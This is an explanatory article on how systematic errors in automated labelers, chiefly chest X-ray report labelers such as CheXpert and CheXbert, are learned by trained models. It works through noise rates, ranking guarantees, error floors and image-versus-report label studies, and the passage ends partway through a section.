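# How systematic errors in automated labelers become learned concepts in trained models

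## Automated labels and the two kinds of error in them

A label is the answer that accompanies a training example, such as "enlarged heart" or "normal heart" for a chest X-ray. Training adjusts a model until its outputs match the labels. People used to write most labels by hand, but programs and other models now write a large share of them, and these automated labelers make errors. A model often learns the right concept despite the errors, but sometimes it learns the errors as part of the concept.

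Suppose a radiologist compares a patient's chest X-ray with last month's and writes "no change in heart size". This could describe a normal heart or an enlarged one. A labeling program finds a mention of heart size but no word for enlargement, so it records a normal heart. If the heart was already enlarged last month, an image model trained on that record gets a picture of an enlarged heart labeled "normal". The training data will probably contain more of these errors, since patients with long-standing heart disease tend to come back for X-rays.

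That exact wording is an illustration, but the problem occurs in real labelers. *CheXpert* (Irvin, Rajpurkar and colleagues, 2019) gives "heart size is stable" as an example of an ambiguous sentence, and its labeling program, also called CheXpert, is designed to output "uncertain" for such cases. The paper then tests several ways of using the uncertain labels to train an image model. One of them, U-Zeroes, changes every "uncertain" to "no", so a heart described only as stable is labeled normal. *CheXbert* (Smit, Jain and colleagues, 2020) found that the same program made errors in both directions on the word "unchanged". It output "negative" for a widened central chest when the report described unchanged contours, and "positive" for an enlarged heart when the report described an unchanged cardiac silhouette. The correct label was "uncertain" both times. *Enhancing chest X-ray datasets with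 privacy-preserving large language models* (Bigolin Lanfredi, Mukherjee and Summers, 2024) describes a later labeler, built on a language model, that has a separate category, "Stable", for reports that make a comparison without stating whether the finding is present.

### Why machines write the labels

Researchers use automated labelers because paying radiologists to label large datasets would cost too much. The CheXpert dataset holds 224,316 X-rays from 65,240 patients. Radiologists labeled images directly for only 700 studies, which Irvin and colleagues set aside for validation and testing. The labeling program labeled the rest from the written reports. Smit and colleagues found that it takes about 36 hours on one processor core to label 190,460 reports, while their own neural-network labeler takes about 18 minutes on a graphics card.

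Three kinds of labeler appear repeatedly below. The first is a program that extracts labels from text written for another purpose. In *MIMIC-CXR-JPG, a large publicly available database of labeled chest radiographs*, Johnson, Pollard and colleagues (2019) ran two such programs on the radiology reports for 377,110 X-rays.

AI judges are language models that evaluate text, typically by comparing two answers to a question and picking the better one. Developers can train a model on these choices directly or use them to build a reward model, a separate model that scores any answer. Language models also label single texts. *The Hidden Assumptions Behind AI Labels* (Casanova, Kocielnik and Alvarez, 2026) describes researchers using these models to classify thousands of posts or survey responses in minutes, work that once took teams of trained coders.

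A verifier marks an answer right or wrong, for example by running code against a set of tests or comparing the last line of a calculation with an answer key. Verifiers are used mainly in reinforcement learning, where the model in training (the policy) produces answers, receives the marks as reward, and shifts toward whatever gets more reward. The answers a verifier marks therefore change as the policy changes, unlike the fixed set of documents that a report labeler processes.

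### Target, recorded label and error rates

The intended target, written Y, is what the designers want the label to record, for instance whether the heart in this image is enlarged. The recorded label, written Ỹ, is what the labeler actually outputs. For yes-or-no labels there are two ways to go wrong. The false-positive rate ρ+ is the chance that the labeler outputs yes when the target is no, and the false-negative rate ρ− is the chance that it outputs no when the target is yes. Youden's index combines them:

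J = 1 − ρ+ − ρ−

A perfect labeler has J = 1. At J = 0, the labeler outputs yes as often for normal hearts as for enlarged ones, so the recorded label carries no information about the target. When J is below zero, the labeler outputs yes more often for normal hearts than for enlarged ones.

In *Discordance Analysis Between Automated Cardiothoracic Ratio Measurements and NLP-Extracted Cardiomegaly Labels*, Li, Dere and colleagues (2025) measured the width of the heart relative to the chest in 246,904 X-rays, counted the heart as enlarged if the ratio was above 0.55, and compared the results with CheXpert's labels.

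| Measured heart | CheXpert: enlarged | CheXpert: not enlarged |
|---|---|---|
| Ratio above 0.55 | 4.2% | 13% |
| Ratio of 0.55 or less | 1.4% | 81% |

If we take the measurement as the target, the labeler misses about three in four enlarged hearts (ρ− = 13 / (13 + 4.2) ≈ 0.76) and labels about 2% of the others as enlarged (ρ+ = 1.4 / (1.4 + 81) ≈ 0.02). J is roughly 0.23. The same calculation for a language model reading the same reports gives a miss rate of about 0.57. The measurement also came from an automated program and depends on one cutoff, so its faults affect these rates.

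The rates don't show which hearts the labeler misses. An error is random when its chance depends only on the intended target. It is systematic when its chance depends on some other property of the example, so that someone who knew the property could predict the error. The rates then vary with the example x and are written ρ+(x) and ρ−(x). Song, Kim and colleagues (2020), in *Learning from Noisy Labels with Deep Neural Networks*, call the two kinds instance-independent and instance-dependent label noise, and note that most methods for handling noise assume the instance-independent kind.

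Grading a school exam can produce both kinds of error. A teacher who misreads one answer in fifty, regardless of question or pupil, makes random errors, while a teacher whose answer key is wrong on question 7 makes a systematic one. Pupils who study their returned papers can learn the wrong answer to question 7, but they can learn nothing from the random misreadings.

Both kinds of error can occur at the same rate. A labeler that misses 20 of 100 enlarged hearts has ρ− = 0.2 whether those 20 are random or are exactly the 20 patients in intensive care. *From Ground Truth to Measurement* (Chew, Eckman and colleagues, 2026) divides human labeling error into the difficulty of the item, the annotator's consistent tendencies, and temporary circumstances such as fatigue. Across fifty annotators, these tendencies partly cancel out, but a single program often labels a whole dataset and applies the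 same tendencies to every example.

### Fitting a model and scoring it

A classifier is a function with adjustable numbers, called weights, that turns an input into a probability. During training, each example is given a penalty, called the loss. When a model gives a heart an 80% chance of being enlarged, the usual loss is −ln 0.8, or 0.22, if the recorded label is "enlarged", and −ln 0.2, or 1.61, if it is "normal". An optimizer adjusts all the weights slightly to lower the average loss on a small batch (16 images for Irvin and colleagues), then moves to the next batch. The loss is calculated from the recorded label, not the target Y. A large network can even memorize wrong labels. Song and colleagues cite experiments in which networks fitted a whole training set at any proportion of wrong labels.

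Between the input and the final probability, a network computes many intermediate numbers, called activations. A feature is a property of the input that some pattern in these activations tracks. In a chest X-ray model, one feature might track the width of the heart's outline and another the presence of tubes and wires. The last layer computes a weighted sum of the features. Training favors any feature that helps predict the recorded label, including one that helps only because it predicts the labeler's errors. For example, *VisualCheXbert* (Jain, Smit and colleagues, 2021) points out that radiologists in intensive care often leave an enlarged heart unmentioned unless something has changed. Patients there also often have tubes that show on the film, so a model could plausibly lower its loss by treating tubes as weak evidence for the label "normal heart". A labeler error is imitable if the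 model can predict it from its features. Some systematic errors are not imitable, because the property that causes them leaves no trace in the image.

AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, measures how well a model's scores separate positive cases from negative ones. It equals the chance that a random positive case scores above a random negative one, so guessing gives 0.5 and perfect separation gives 1. Suppose three enlarged hearts score 0.9, 0.7 and 0.4, and two normal hearts score 0.6 and 0.2. The enlarged heart scores higher in five of the six possible pairs, so the AUROC is 0.83. If the labeler wrongly records the third enlarged heart as normal, the positives are 0.9 and 0.7, the negatives are 0.6, 0.4 and 0.2, and the AUROC rises to 1 even though the model has not changed. *Limitations of Public Chest Radiography Datasets for Artificial Intelligence* (2025)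 warns of the same effect on a larger scale, where a model can look excellent against flawed labels but fail against a consensus of radiologists.

Kappa measures agreement between two sets of labels beyond what chance would give. If p is the observed agreement and c is the agreement to expect when each labeler keeps its own share of yeses but hands them out at random, then

κ = (p − c) / (1 − c)

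In Li and colleagues' table, the measurement and CheXpert agree on about 85.5% of X-rays. Both find most hearts normal, so chance alone would produce 79.1% agreement, and kappa, which corrects for chance, is only about 0.31. Raw agreement can therefore rank two comparisons in the wrong order. In *Cross-Domain Chest Radiograph Report Generation Under Dataset Shift* (Sun, Jiang and Chen, 2026), two medical trainees checked machine-written X-ray reports. They agreed on whether a report had a major omission only 78.1% of the time, but their kappa was higher, at 0.543.

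### Slips, conventions and disputed targets

People use "label error" for three different things, and the remedies differ.

A slip is a failure of the labeler at its own task, which better rules or a better reader can repair. Smit and colleagues found that CheXpert recorded a fracture from a report containing "no evidence of pneumothorax or bony fracture" because the phrase matched none of its rules for negation. Slips can be systematic. Sun and colleagues examined CheXpert's labels for 401 machine-written reports. It had marked 393 as showing an enlarged heart, but all 393 contained "heart size" together with "within normal limits", and none contained "enlarged". This slip reversed a comparison between two versions of the report-writing model. The version that led on overall agreement with the reference labels fell behind once the researchers left out the heart category.

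No such repair fixes a labeling convention that differs from the target. In *When Repository Labels Are Not Image-Level Truth*, Agudelo-Londoño, Pino-Román and colleagues (2026) had radiologists review 2,160 studies from the MIMIC-CXR collection. The radiologists found enlarged hearts in 1,080 studies, but the recorded labels were positive in only 14 of those. Of the 1,066 misses, 55 came from reports that denied enlargement. The other 94.8% came from reports that never mentioned it, which the usual convention counts as negative. Kappa and J were both 0.011 (they are equal when half the cases are positive). The miss rate cannot be this high across the whole collection, where Johnson and colleagues count 17.2% of training studies as positive for an enlarged heart. The reviewed group was selected, and excluded portable X-rays and patients who went to intensive care. The breakdown of the misses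 is more useful than the rate, because it traces most of them to what radiologists choose to write down.

Human labelers follow conventions too. In the study by Jain and colleagues, radiologists labeling reports were told to mark only the most specific finding, so they did not mark a report of an enlarged heart for the broader category of an enlarged central chest. For that category, 223 of 500 studies were labeled positive from the image but negative from the report, while only 5 were the reverse. The researchers suspect that the instruction caused this difference. AI judges follow conventions that nobody wrote down. Casanova and colleagues gave nine language models five datasets of possibly toxic text, each with its own definition of toxicity. The models did better when their own description of toxicity was close to the dataset's definition. Improved prompts corrected only 34.8% of the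 mistakes the models had made without those prompts.

In the "no change in heart size" case, the image model receives the label "no" whether the error is a slip or a convention. It is a slip if the labeler outputs "no" when its rules call for "uncertain", and a convention if the team decides to count every "uncertain" as "no".

When a target is disputed, experts disagree about the correct label. *Caveats in Generating Medical Imaging Labels from Radiology Reports* (2019) describes borderline heart enlargement, which the radiologist labeling images tended to ignore and the radiologist writing the report might mention with caveats. Neither is plainly wrong, so error rates have no meaning until someone decides whose judgment counts. Dataset builders usually decide by vote. Irvin and colleagues, for example, took the majority of three radiologists for one set of images and of five for another.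 Chew and colleagues distinguish tasks with one shared truth from tasks, such as judging hate speech, where annotators may each hold a different but defensible truth. A majority vote suits the first kind of task, but in the second it counts a minority reading as an error even when that reading is defensible.

Once the designers have chosen a target, the question is when a model trained on Ỹ learns Y and when it learns to imitate the labeler. Smit and colleagues saw both outcomes in a single model, which they trained only on CheXpert's labels for radiology reports. The model recognized an enlarged heart from the misspelling "cariomegaly", which CheXpert had missed, but it repeated CheXpert's mistake on the unchanged cardiac silhouette.

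## What a perfect learner takes from wrong labels

Real models train on limited data and fit it imperfectly, so their mistakes have several causes. To isolate the effect of the labels, we can start with an ideal learner that has unlimited examples and can represent any pattern in them. Any difference between this learner's answers and the target comes from the labels.

### The chance of a recorded yes

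η(x) (the Greek letter eta) is the chance that the target is yes for an example x. For a chest X-ray, this is the share of all X-rays looking like x that come from patients with enlarged hearts. It is close to 0 or 1 for clear images and close to 0.5 for borderline ones.

The labeler can output yes for x in two ways:

- The target is yes, and the labeler does not miss it. This has chance η(x) × (1 − ρ−(x)).
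- The target is no, and the labeler wrongly outputs yes. This has chance (1 − η(x)) × ρ+(x).

Adding the two gives the chance of a recorded yes, written η̃(x):

η̃(x) = (1 − ρ−(x)) η(x) + ρ+(x) (1 − η(x))

Collecting the terms that contain η(x) gives a shorter form:

η̃(x) = ρ+(x) + J(x) η(x), where J(x) = 1 − ρ+(x) − ρ−(x)

Menon, van Rooyen and Natarajan (2016), in *Learning from Binary Labels with Instance-Dependent Corruption*, build their whole analysis on this formula. (They and several later papers attach the plus sign to the true label, so their ρ+ is the rate of misses.)

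The ideal learner arrives at η̃(x) because that value minimizes the average loss. Suppose 100 X-rays look the same to the model and the labeler has recorded yes for 60 of them. If the model gives them all a probability of 0.9, the average loss is about 0.98. At 0.6 it is about 0.67, the minimum. The loss is always lowest when the predicted probability equals the share of recorded yeses, and calculating it doesn't involve the target.

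### Errors at a constant rate

When errors are random, ρ+ and ρ− are the same for every example, so η̃ is a straight line in η with slope J, going from ρ+ at η = 0 to 1 − ρ− at η = 1. If J is positive, examples that are more likely to be positive are also more likely to have a recorded yes, which keeps the examples in the same order. AUROC depends only on that order, so a perfect learner trained on the recorded labels reaches the same AUROC against the target as one trained on flawless labels. If J is 0, the line is flat and the order is lost, and if J is negative, the order is reversed.

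Wrong labels do change the probabilities a perfect learner gives. Li and colleagues' comparison of heart measurements with CheXpert's labels gave a miss rate of about 0.76 and a false-positive rate of about 0.02. If those errors were random, a perfect learner would give a definitely enlarged heart a probability of only 0.24, and a definitely normal one 0.02. It would still rank the hearts perfectly, but with the usual cutoff of 0.5 it would call every heart normal.

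To find the right cutoff, put η = 0.5 into the formula:

cutoff = ρ+ + J/2 = 0.5 + (ρ+ − ρ−)/2

With the rates above, the cutoff drops to about 0.13. It stays at 0.5 only if the labeler makes both kinds of error at the same rate. If every case is clear, so that η is always 0 or 1, any cutoff between ρ+ and 1 − ρ− works. That range includes 0.5 if both rates are below 0.5.

Some users need a cutoff other than 0.5. For example, a hospital might want to follow up every patient with at least a 10% chance of a dangerous condition. A cutoff of t on the target becomes ρ+ + Jt on the recorded labels, so if both error rates are 0.2, the hospital should follow up patients whose score is at least 26%. Menon and colleagues show that when the error rates are equal, 0.5 is the only cutoff that stays the same.

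Moving the cutoff correctly requires knowing the error rates, which usually can't be determined from the recorded labels alone. *Model-agnostic information transfer and fusion for classification with label noise* (Zhu, Zhang and Ren, 2026) estimates them from a small set of expert-checked examples. If the rates are constant, the estimated miss rate is the share of expert-confirmed positives that the labeler recorded as negative.

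Random errors do little harm even to a learner that can only choose among a few imperfect classifiers. Diochnos (2026) explains in *Fundamentals for Binary Classification Under Label Noise* that random classification noise, where the labeler flips every label with the same probability, preserves the expected ranking of the classifiers. Suppose the labeler flips 20% of labels. A classifier that is wrong on 5% of targets will disagree with 23% of the recorded labels, and one that is wrong on 10% will disagree with 26%. The better classifier still disagrees with fewer labels, but the gap has shrunk from five points to three, so the learner needs more examples to detect it. As a rule of thumb, halving J quadruples the number of examples needed.

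### Early experiments with random errors

Experiments in 2017 and 2018 showed how much random label error a real neural network can tolerate. In *Who Said What* (2018), Guan, Gulshan and colleagues corrupted the labels of 50,000 training images from MNIST, a standard collection of handwritten digits, then tested the trained network on correctly labeled images.

| Share of training labels that were wrong | Test error |
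|---|---|
| 0% | 1.01% |
| 50% | 2.29% |
| 80% | 8.23% |

A network trained on digit labels that were wrong 80% of the time still classified more than 90% of digits correctly. The wrong labels were spread evenly over the nine other digits, so an image of a 4 had a 20% chance of being labeled "4" and about a 9% chance of getting each other label. The correct label was still the most common one, so a learner that picks the most common label gets the digit right.

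The researchers corrupted each label only once, before training, so the network had to average out the errors across different images of the same digit rather than by seeing the same image again. They concluded that a network's performance is not limited by its teacher's accuracy, "provided the teacher's errors are random".

In *Deep Learning is Robust to Massive Label Noise*, Rolnick, Veit and colleagues (2017) added up to 100 randomly labeled digits for every correctly labeled one. Some random labels are correct by chance, so at the highest noise level about 11 labels in 101 were right. Guessing every label would have gotten about 10 right. A network trained on this mixture still reached more than 90% accuracy.

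They also tried errors that favored particular wrong answers. They trained a network on a small part of the data to find which digits it confused, then made the wrong labels favor those digits, so that a 4 might be labeled "9" more often than "0". There were 20 noisy labels for each clean one. Accuracy stayed close to its level with evenly spread errors until the favored wrong label was almost as common as the correct one, and then it fell. Errors that favored confusable digits did slightly less damage than errors that favored randomly chosen digits.

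Rolnick and colleagues suggested that this could help explain why models often do well on real datasets with many wrong labels. Researchers have since disagreed about what the result implies for AI safety. One limit of the experiment is that the chance of each wrong label depended on the digit but not on the particular image. Every 4 was equally likely to be labeled "9", whether it was neatly written or looked like a 9. These errors have a pattern, but they are still random in the sense used here. A human labeler would probably make most such mistakes on the 4s that look like 9s.

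Rolnick and colleagues also suggested how networks learn despite wrong labels. Within each batch, random wrong labels pull the weights in different directions and roughly cancel out, while the correct labels, being slightly more common, pull in the same direction. In an infinitely large batch, more noise would make each adjustment smaller without changing its direction. Because the adjustments are smaller, the network needs more data. With 10 noisy labels per clean one, it needed about 2,000 clean labels to reach 90% accuracy, and with 50 it needed about 10,000.

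The errors cancel only if they have nothing in common. If the labeler makes the same mistake on every image of a certain type, those errors also pull in one direction and add up.

### Errors that follow a property of the example

Label errors in real datasets usually depend on some property of the example. *Benchmarking Instance-Dependent Label Noise with Controlled Corruptions* (2026) points out that hard, ambiguous or degraded inputs are more likely to receive wrong labels.

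Suppose 1,000 of 10,000 X-rays clearly show a certain finding. The labeler misses 200 of them and produces no false positives.

Suppose first that the 200 misses are random. Each positive image then had an 80% chance of being labeled positive, so a perfect learner gives every positive a probability of 0.8 and every negative a probability of 0. With a cutoff of 0.5, it finds all 1,000 positives, including the 200 that the labeler missed.

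Now suppose the 200 misses are exactly the positives on portable films, which staff take at the bedside in intensive care. The model can recognize these films, for instance by the tubes and wires in them. The share of recorded yeses is zero among portable films, whatever the image shows, and 100% among positives on other films. The perfect learner reproduces both patterns and misses all 200 patients.

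| Misses | Model | Accuracy against recorded labels | Accuracy against the target |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random | Perfect learner | 98% | 100% |
| All on portable films | Perfect learner | 100% | 98% |
| All on portable films | Right about every patient | 98% | 100% |

A developer who can test only against the recorded labels would choose the model that misses 200 sick people over the one that misses none. Using AUROC would lead to the same choice. If tied scores count as half, the model that copies the labeler gets 1.0 against the recorded labels and 0.9 against the target, while the correct model gets 0.99 and 1.0.

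This happens only because the model can imitate the error. If it couldn't recognize portable films, it couldn't distinguish among the 1,000 positives, so it would give each a score of 0.8 and find the 200 after all.

This can happen even if the labeler catches some of the positives on portable films. For a clear positive, η(x) is 1 and the formula reduces to 1 − ρ−(x), the chance that the labeler does not miss it. Wherever the labeler misses clear positives more than half the time, that chance is below 0.5 and the learner predicts no. More data makes this error more likely. If the labeler misses 70% of the positives on portable films, the true rate of yes labels among them is 30%. An estimate from 100 such films will typically be off by about five points, and an estimate from 10,000 by about half a point. A learner with only a handful of these films might predict yes by luck, but one with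 thousands almost certainly won't.

Lowering the cutoff helps in some of these cases. If the labeler misses 70% of portable positives and makes no other errors, the right cutoff is 0.15 for portable films and 0.5 for the rest. A single cutoff of 0.15 for all films would find the portable positives, but it would also flag many doubtful cases on ordinary films. If the labeler misses every portable positive, J(x) is zero for all portable films, and no cutoff can separate sick patients from healthy ones on those films.

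Wrong labels can distort how the learner ranks films even when its yes-or-no answers are right. If the labeler misses only 40% of positives on portable films, the learner gives a definite positive on a portable film a score of 0.6 and still classifies it as positive. But it gives 0.7 to an ordinary film with a 70% chance of showing the finding, so the less certain film ranks higher.

One kind of systematic error leaves the yes-or-no answers alone. Suppose that for each example the labeler is equally likely to make either kind of error, with a chance f(x) that varies from example to example but stays below one half. Blurred images, for instance, might have a high f(x) whether or not the finding is present. The formula then becomes:

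η̃(x) − 0.5 = (1 − 2f(x)) × (η(x) − 0.5)

The factor 1 − 2f(x) is positive, so η̃ is above 0.5 exactly when η is. Menon and colleagues prove that a method that learns to predict such recorded labels as well as possible also learns to predict the target as well as possible. Report labelers do not fit this description, because when a radiologist leaves an enlarged heart out of a report, the labeler misses it, and no false positive elsewhere balances the miss.

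### When the ranking survives

Menon and colleagues also give conditions under which the order of the examples survives even though the error rates vary. J(x) must be above zero everywhere, so that each recorded label carries some information. Beyond that, they require three things:

- The error rates depend on the example only through a score that ranks examples in the same order as η.
- Both rates are highest for borderline examples and never rise as examples become clearer in either direction.
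- As examples become more likely to be positive, the miss rate minus the false-positive rate never increases.

If all of these hold, an example with a higher η also has a higher η̃, so a model that ranks examples as well as possible for the recorded labels also does so for the target.

The conditions describe a labeler that makes more mistakes on difficult cases than on easy ones, which the researchers consider a reasonable model of human annotators. They tested this on images of 6s and 7s, flipping labels more often for digits near the line dividing the two. With about 30% of the training labels flipped, an ordinary linear model was still 94.5% accurate on correctly labeled test images. Isotron, an algorithm suited to this kind of noise, reached 95.7%.

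In intensive care, labeling errors are not tied to how difficult the case is. Two hearts can be equally and obviously enlarged, yet the labeler misses one because it appears on a portable film. The error rate then depends on where the patient was, which no ranking by η can capture.

The order can also fail when errors become more common as cases become clearer. Menon and colleagues give an example in which both error rates equal half the probability that the case is positive. An image with a 75% chance of being positive then has a 56% chance of being labeled positive, while one with a 95% chance of being positive has only a 52% chance, so the more certain case ranks lower. Something similar could happen if radiologists stopped mentioning a severe finding because everyone on the ward already knew about it.

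In another of their examples, error rates depend on η and never increase with distance from the borderline, but the recorded labels still put some examples in the wrong order. The labeler misses no positives and makes false positives only on examples that are at most 50% likely to be positive. If that false-positive rate is 0.4, an example with η = 0.5 has a 70% chance of a recorded yes. An example with η = 0.6 has only a 60% chance, because the labeler makes no false positives above η = 0.5. The requirement on the difference between the two rates rules this case out.

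These guarantees also assume a learner that can represent any function. A simpler model, such as a linear one, may have to give up accuracy on some examples to fit others. Label error rates that vary across examples can change which ones it fits.

### The error floor

*Binary Classification with Instance and Label Dependent Label Noise* (Im and Grigas, 2023) proves that, in general, no training method can undo systematic errors using only the recorded labels. The proof lets both error rates vary freely as long as their sum never exceeds some number ρ below 1. For any method and any number of recorded labels, some combination of truth and labeler leaves the average error at least ρ/16 above the best achievable.

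The proof constructs two situations that produce the same recorded labels. An example with ρ = 0.5 uses 300 borderline X-rays that look alike.

| | X-rays with the finding | Labeler's errors | Recorded yeses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Situation A | 200 | misses 50 | 150 |
| Situation B | 100 | adds 50 false positives | 150 |

The best answer for these images is yes in situation A and no in situation B. But the recorded labels are half yes and half no in both, so a method that gets one situation right must get the other wrong. Labeling another million similar X-rays wouldn't help, because half a million of the labels would be yes in either situation.

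Im and Grigas include some examples whose target is certain, because these examples solve the problem when error rates are constant. If an image is definitely positive, the share of similar images labeled negative equals the miss rate, and the learner can apply that rate to all images. When error rates vary, the miss rate on clear images gives no information about the rate on borderline ones.

The floor of ρ/16 is a worst case. It is about 3% when ρ = 0.5, and many datasets will have no floor at all. Im and Grigas also prove that ordinary training that ignores the errors ends up at most 3ρ above the best error rate available to that type of model, plus a term that shrinks as the data grows. This upper limit is of little use when ρ is above one third, since no error rate can exceed 100%. But both limits are proportional to ρ, so the researchers conclude that, without further assumptions, more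 elaborate methods cannot improve on ordinary training by more than a constant factor.

*Label Noise: Ignorance Is Bliss* (Zhu, Gangrade and colleagues, 2024) shows more precisely where the floor comes from. It measures how much of the original signal remains in each example as the distance of η̃ from 0.5 divided by the distance of η from 0.5, or as zero if the two are on opposite sides of 0.5. Let ε be the share of examples whose remaining signal is below some chosen level. For yes-or-no labels, no method can guarantee an excess error below ε/2, and ordinary training achieves about ε once it has enough data. The two figures differ by a factor of two because someone who knew which examples were affected could guess at random on those and get half of them right.

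The raw error rate can therefore be misleading. In both versions of the intensive-care example, 2% of all labels are wrong. If the misses are random, every example keeps at least 60% of its signal and there is no error floor. If they all fall on portable films, the signal is zero for those 200 images, and ordinary training gets all of them wrong.

Zhu, Gangrade and colleagues found a similar gap in real data. CIFAR-10N is a set of small photographs in ten categories, labeled by people, and in its worst version about 40% of the labels are wrong. The researchers compared a classifier trained on the correct labels with one trained on that version, and estimated that the signal is zero for at most 4% of images. A linear classifier trained on the version with 40% wrong labels reached 95.7% accuracy.

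That classifier used features from DINOv2, a large image model trained on unlabeled pictures, so the faulty labels did not shape those features. When the researchers trained a full network from scratch, accuracy fell as the noise increased, because random errors that would not affect a perfect learner can still reduce the accuracy of a network that memorizes them.

The same paper works out exactly when a perfect learner is unaffected by label errors. If every example has one definite correct answer, the correct label must be the most common one for each kind of example. For yes-or-no labels, both error rates must be below one half for every kind of example. With ten categories and evenly spread errors, up to 90% of the labels can be wrong. In simulations with digits, accuracy stayed high until the error rate neared 90%, then collapsed. If some examples are ambiguous, only errors spread evenly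 over all the wrong categories are sure to be harmless.

### Why repeated labels do not help

Averaging several labels for each example, a common way to reduce error, does not help when the labels come from a rule-based program, because the program always gives the same output for the same report.

A language model can give different answers to the same question, so averaging its answers can change the labels. Taking the majority answer reduces errors on reports the model usually labels correctly, but increases them on reports it usually gets wrong. Suppose a developer asks the model about each X-ray report 11 times. If the model misses a particular positive report 30% of the time, and its answers are independent, the majority misses it only 8% of the time. But if the model misses that report 70% of the time, the majority misses it 92% of the time.

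Human experts vary more. Guan and colleagues report that when doctors graded retinal photographs for diabetic eye disease, a doctor who graded the same image twice gave the same grade 70.7% of the time, while two doctors agreed only 55.4% of the time. Asking one doctor repeatedly would average out the variation between that doctor's own readings, but not any consistent tendency to grade too high or too low. Those tendencies partly cancel out only when grades from different doctors are averaged.

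## What chest X-ray labels record

An X-ray examination produces an image and a radiologist's written report. A finding can be labeled from the image (an image label) or from the report's text (a report label). Most labels in the large public datasets are report labels, but the models trained on them usually get only the image. Several research groups have had radiologists label both the image and the report for the same patients, which shows how often the two labels differ and, in many cases, why.

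### From report to label

The CheXpert program works in three stages. It first searches the Impression, the part of a report that summarizes the key findings, for phrases from a list that radiologists compiled by hand. Each match counts as a mention of one of 14 categories: twelve abnormalities, support devices such as tubes and pacemakers, and "No Finding".

The program then classifies each mention by applying rules for uncertainty, then rules for negation, then more rules for uncertainty. The order matters because "cannot exclude pneumothorax" would otherwise match a negation rule for the word "exclude". The program looks for "cannot exclude" first and outputs "uncertain". A mention that matches no rule counts as positive, so the program can record a fracture when the report says "no fracture" in wording the rules don't cover.

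In the last stage, the program combines the mentions of each category into one label. A category is positive if any mention is positive, uncertain if none is positive but at least one is uncertain, and negative if every mention is negated. A category with no mentions stays blank. In an example from Irvin and colleagues, the report describes an "unremarkable cardiomediastinal silhouette", meaning that the outline of the heart and central chest looks normal. The program marks the category for an enlarged central chest negative but leaves the category for an enlarged heart blank.

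Training an image model usually requires yes-or-no labels, so dataset users commonly change blanks to "no". Smit and colleagues counted the program's outputs for 190,460 reports, and their counts show how much this choice affects the labels. The table includes atelectasis (collapse of part of a lung), pleural effusion (fluid around a lung) and pneumothorax (air around a lung).

| Finding | Positive | Uncertain | Negative | Blank | Share of noes that were blanks |
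|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Enlarged heart | 12.2% | 3.5% | 4.1% | 80.2% | 95% |
| Atelectasis | 15.7% | 15.7% | 0.5% | 68.1% | 99% |
| Pleural effusion | 40.4% | 5.0% | 13.2% | 41.4% | 76% |
| Pneumothorax | 9.3% | 1.4% | 25.0% | 64.3% | 72% |

Radiologists often write that there is no pneumothorax, so a fair share of the "no" labels for pneumothorax record that a radiologist saw none. But a "no" label for an enlarged heart nearly always means that the summary didn't mention the heart's size.

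Uncertain labels also need to be converted, and the best conversion depends on the finding. Irvin and colleagues trained image models with several conversions and tested them on 200 studies that three radiologists had labeled from the images. For atelectasis, counting "uncertain" as yes gave an AUROC of 0.858, and counting it as no gave 0.811. For consolidation, where fluid or other material fills the lung's air spaces, counting it as no did better (0.932 against 0.899), though that difference could be due to chance. Reports often describe a shadow as "atelectasis versus consolidation", and the program marks both as uncertain. The three radiologists often decided that such cases were atelectasis and not consolidation. Applying one conversion to both findings would therefore cause systematic errors in at least one of them.

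### A second labeler trained on the first

Smit and colleagues built the labeler CheXbert by training a language model first to reproduce CheXpert's output and then on 1,000 reports that radiologists had labeled. They compared labelers by F1, which combines the share of real cases a labeler finds with the share of its positive labels that are right, and equals 1 for a perfect labeler. On 687 reports from another hospital, CheXbert averaged 0.798, close to a radiologist's 0.805 and above CheXpert's 0.743.

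But CheXbert is not independent of CheXpert. After the first training step, it matched CheXpert's labels on held-out reports with an F1 of 0.977. The second step corrected some of the errors CheXbert had copied, but any that remain will look like agreement between two labelers.

Chandrashekar, Goethert and colleagues (2025), in *Domain Shift Analysis in Chest Radiographs Classification*, ran CheXpert and CheXbert on reports for 91,020 outpatient studies of US veterans and treated disagreement as a sign of unreliable labels. The programs disagreed about an enlarged heart in 13.7% of the veterans' studies, compared with 39.1% in MIMIC-CXR, which comes from a Boston hospital. For an enlarged central chest, CheXpert produced 33,970 positive labels in the veterans' data and CheXbert produced 7,466. At least one program has misread the report when they disagree, but a label they agree on could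 still be an error that CheXbert learned from CheXpert.

The choice of program also changed how good an image model appeared. Chandrashekar and colleagues tested a model trained on MIMIC-CXR on the veterans' X-rays. Its AUROC for enlarged heart was 0.753 against CheXpert's labels and 0.862 against CheXbert's.

### Five hundred studies labeled twice

Reading a report more accurately helps only if the report records what the image shows. Jain and colleagues cite earlier work, including Luke Oakden-Rayner's 2019 review *Exploring large scale public medical image datasets*, as evidence that report labels may not reflect what is visible. They measured the difference on 500 studies from the CheXpert collection. Five radiologists labeled each image without seeing the report or the patient's history, and the majority vote became the image label. Another radiologist labeled the Impression section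 of each report without seeing the image.

Average kappa across eight categories was 0.31 when every uncertain report label was counted as a disagreement with the image label, and 0.43 when every one was counted as an agreement. The table below shows seven of the categories, including edema (fluid in the lungs) and lung opacity (any area that looks abnormally white). Its disagreement counts exclude uncertain labels.

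| Finding | Yes on image | Yes on image, no in report | No on image, yes in report | Kappa |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Enlarged central chest | 253 | 223 | 5 | −0.05 to 0.10 |
| Enlarged heart | 151 | 101 | 15 | 0.29 to 0.34 |
| Lung opacity | 264 | 100 | 50 | 0.40 |
| Atelectasis | 153 | 75 | 31 | −0.01 to 0.46 |
| Edema | 78 | 26 | 49 | 0.34 to 0.49 |
| Pleural effusion | 104 | 11 | 65 | 0.51 to 0.61 |
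| Support devices | 261 | 53 | 13 | 0.74 |

Measured against the image labels, the report labels miss 88% of enlarged central chests, 67% of enlarged hearts and 38% of lung opacities. For pleural effusion, most of the errors are false positives. The report labels miss 11% of cases and add 65 cases that the image readers did not see.

A radiologist assigned these report labels, so a program's errors in reading the reports cannot explain the differences. Jain and colleagues also ran CheXpert on the same reports. Its average F1 against the image labels was 0.54, within the radiologist's range of 0.47 to 0.56, so replacing the program with a radiologist would have improved this score very little.

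### The rules behind the disagreements

Jain and colleagues asked a radiologist to explain the disagreements, using the images, the full reports and both sets of labels. Most of the explanations describe a practice that has the same effect whenever it applies.

The instruction to mark only the most specific finding affected lung opacity as well as the central chest. Edema is a kind of lung opacity, so a report of edema left lung opacity blank, and the blank was then counted as a no. The researchers suspect that this explains many of the 100 missed lung opacities.

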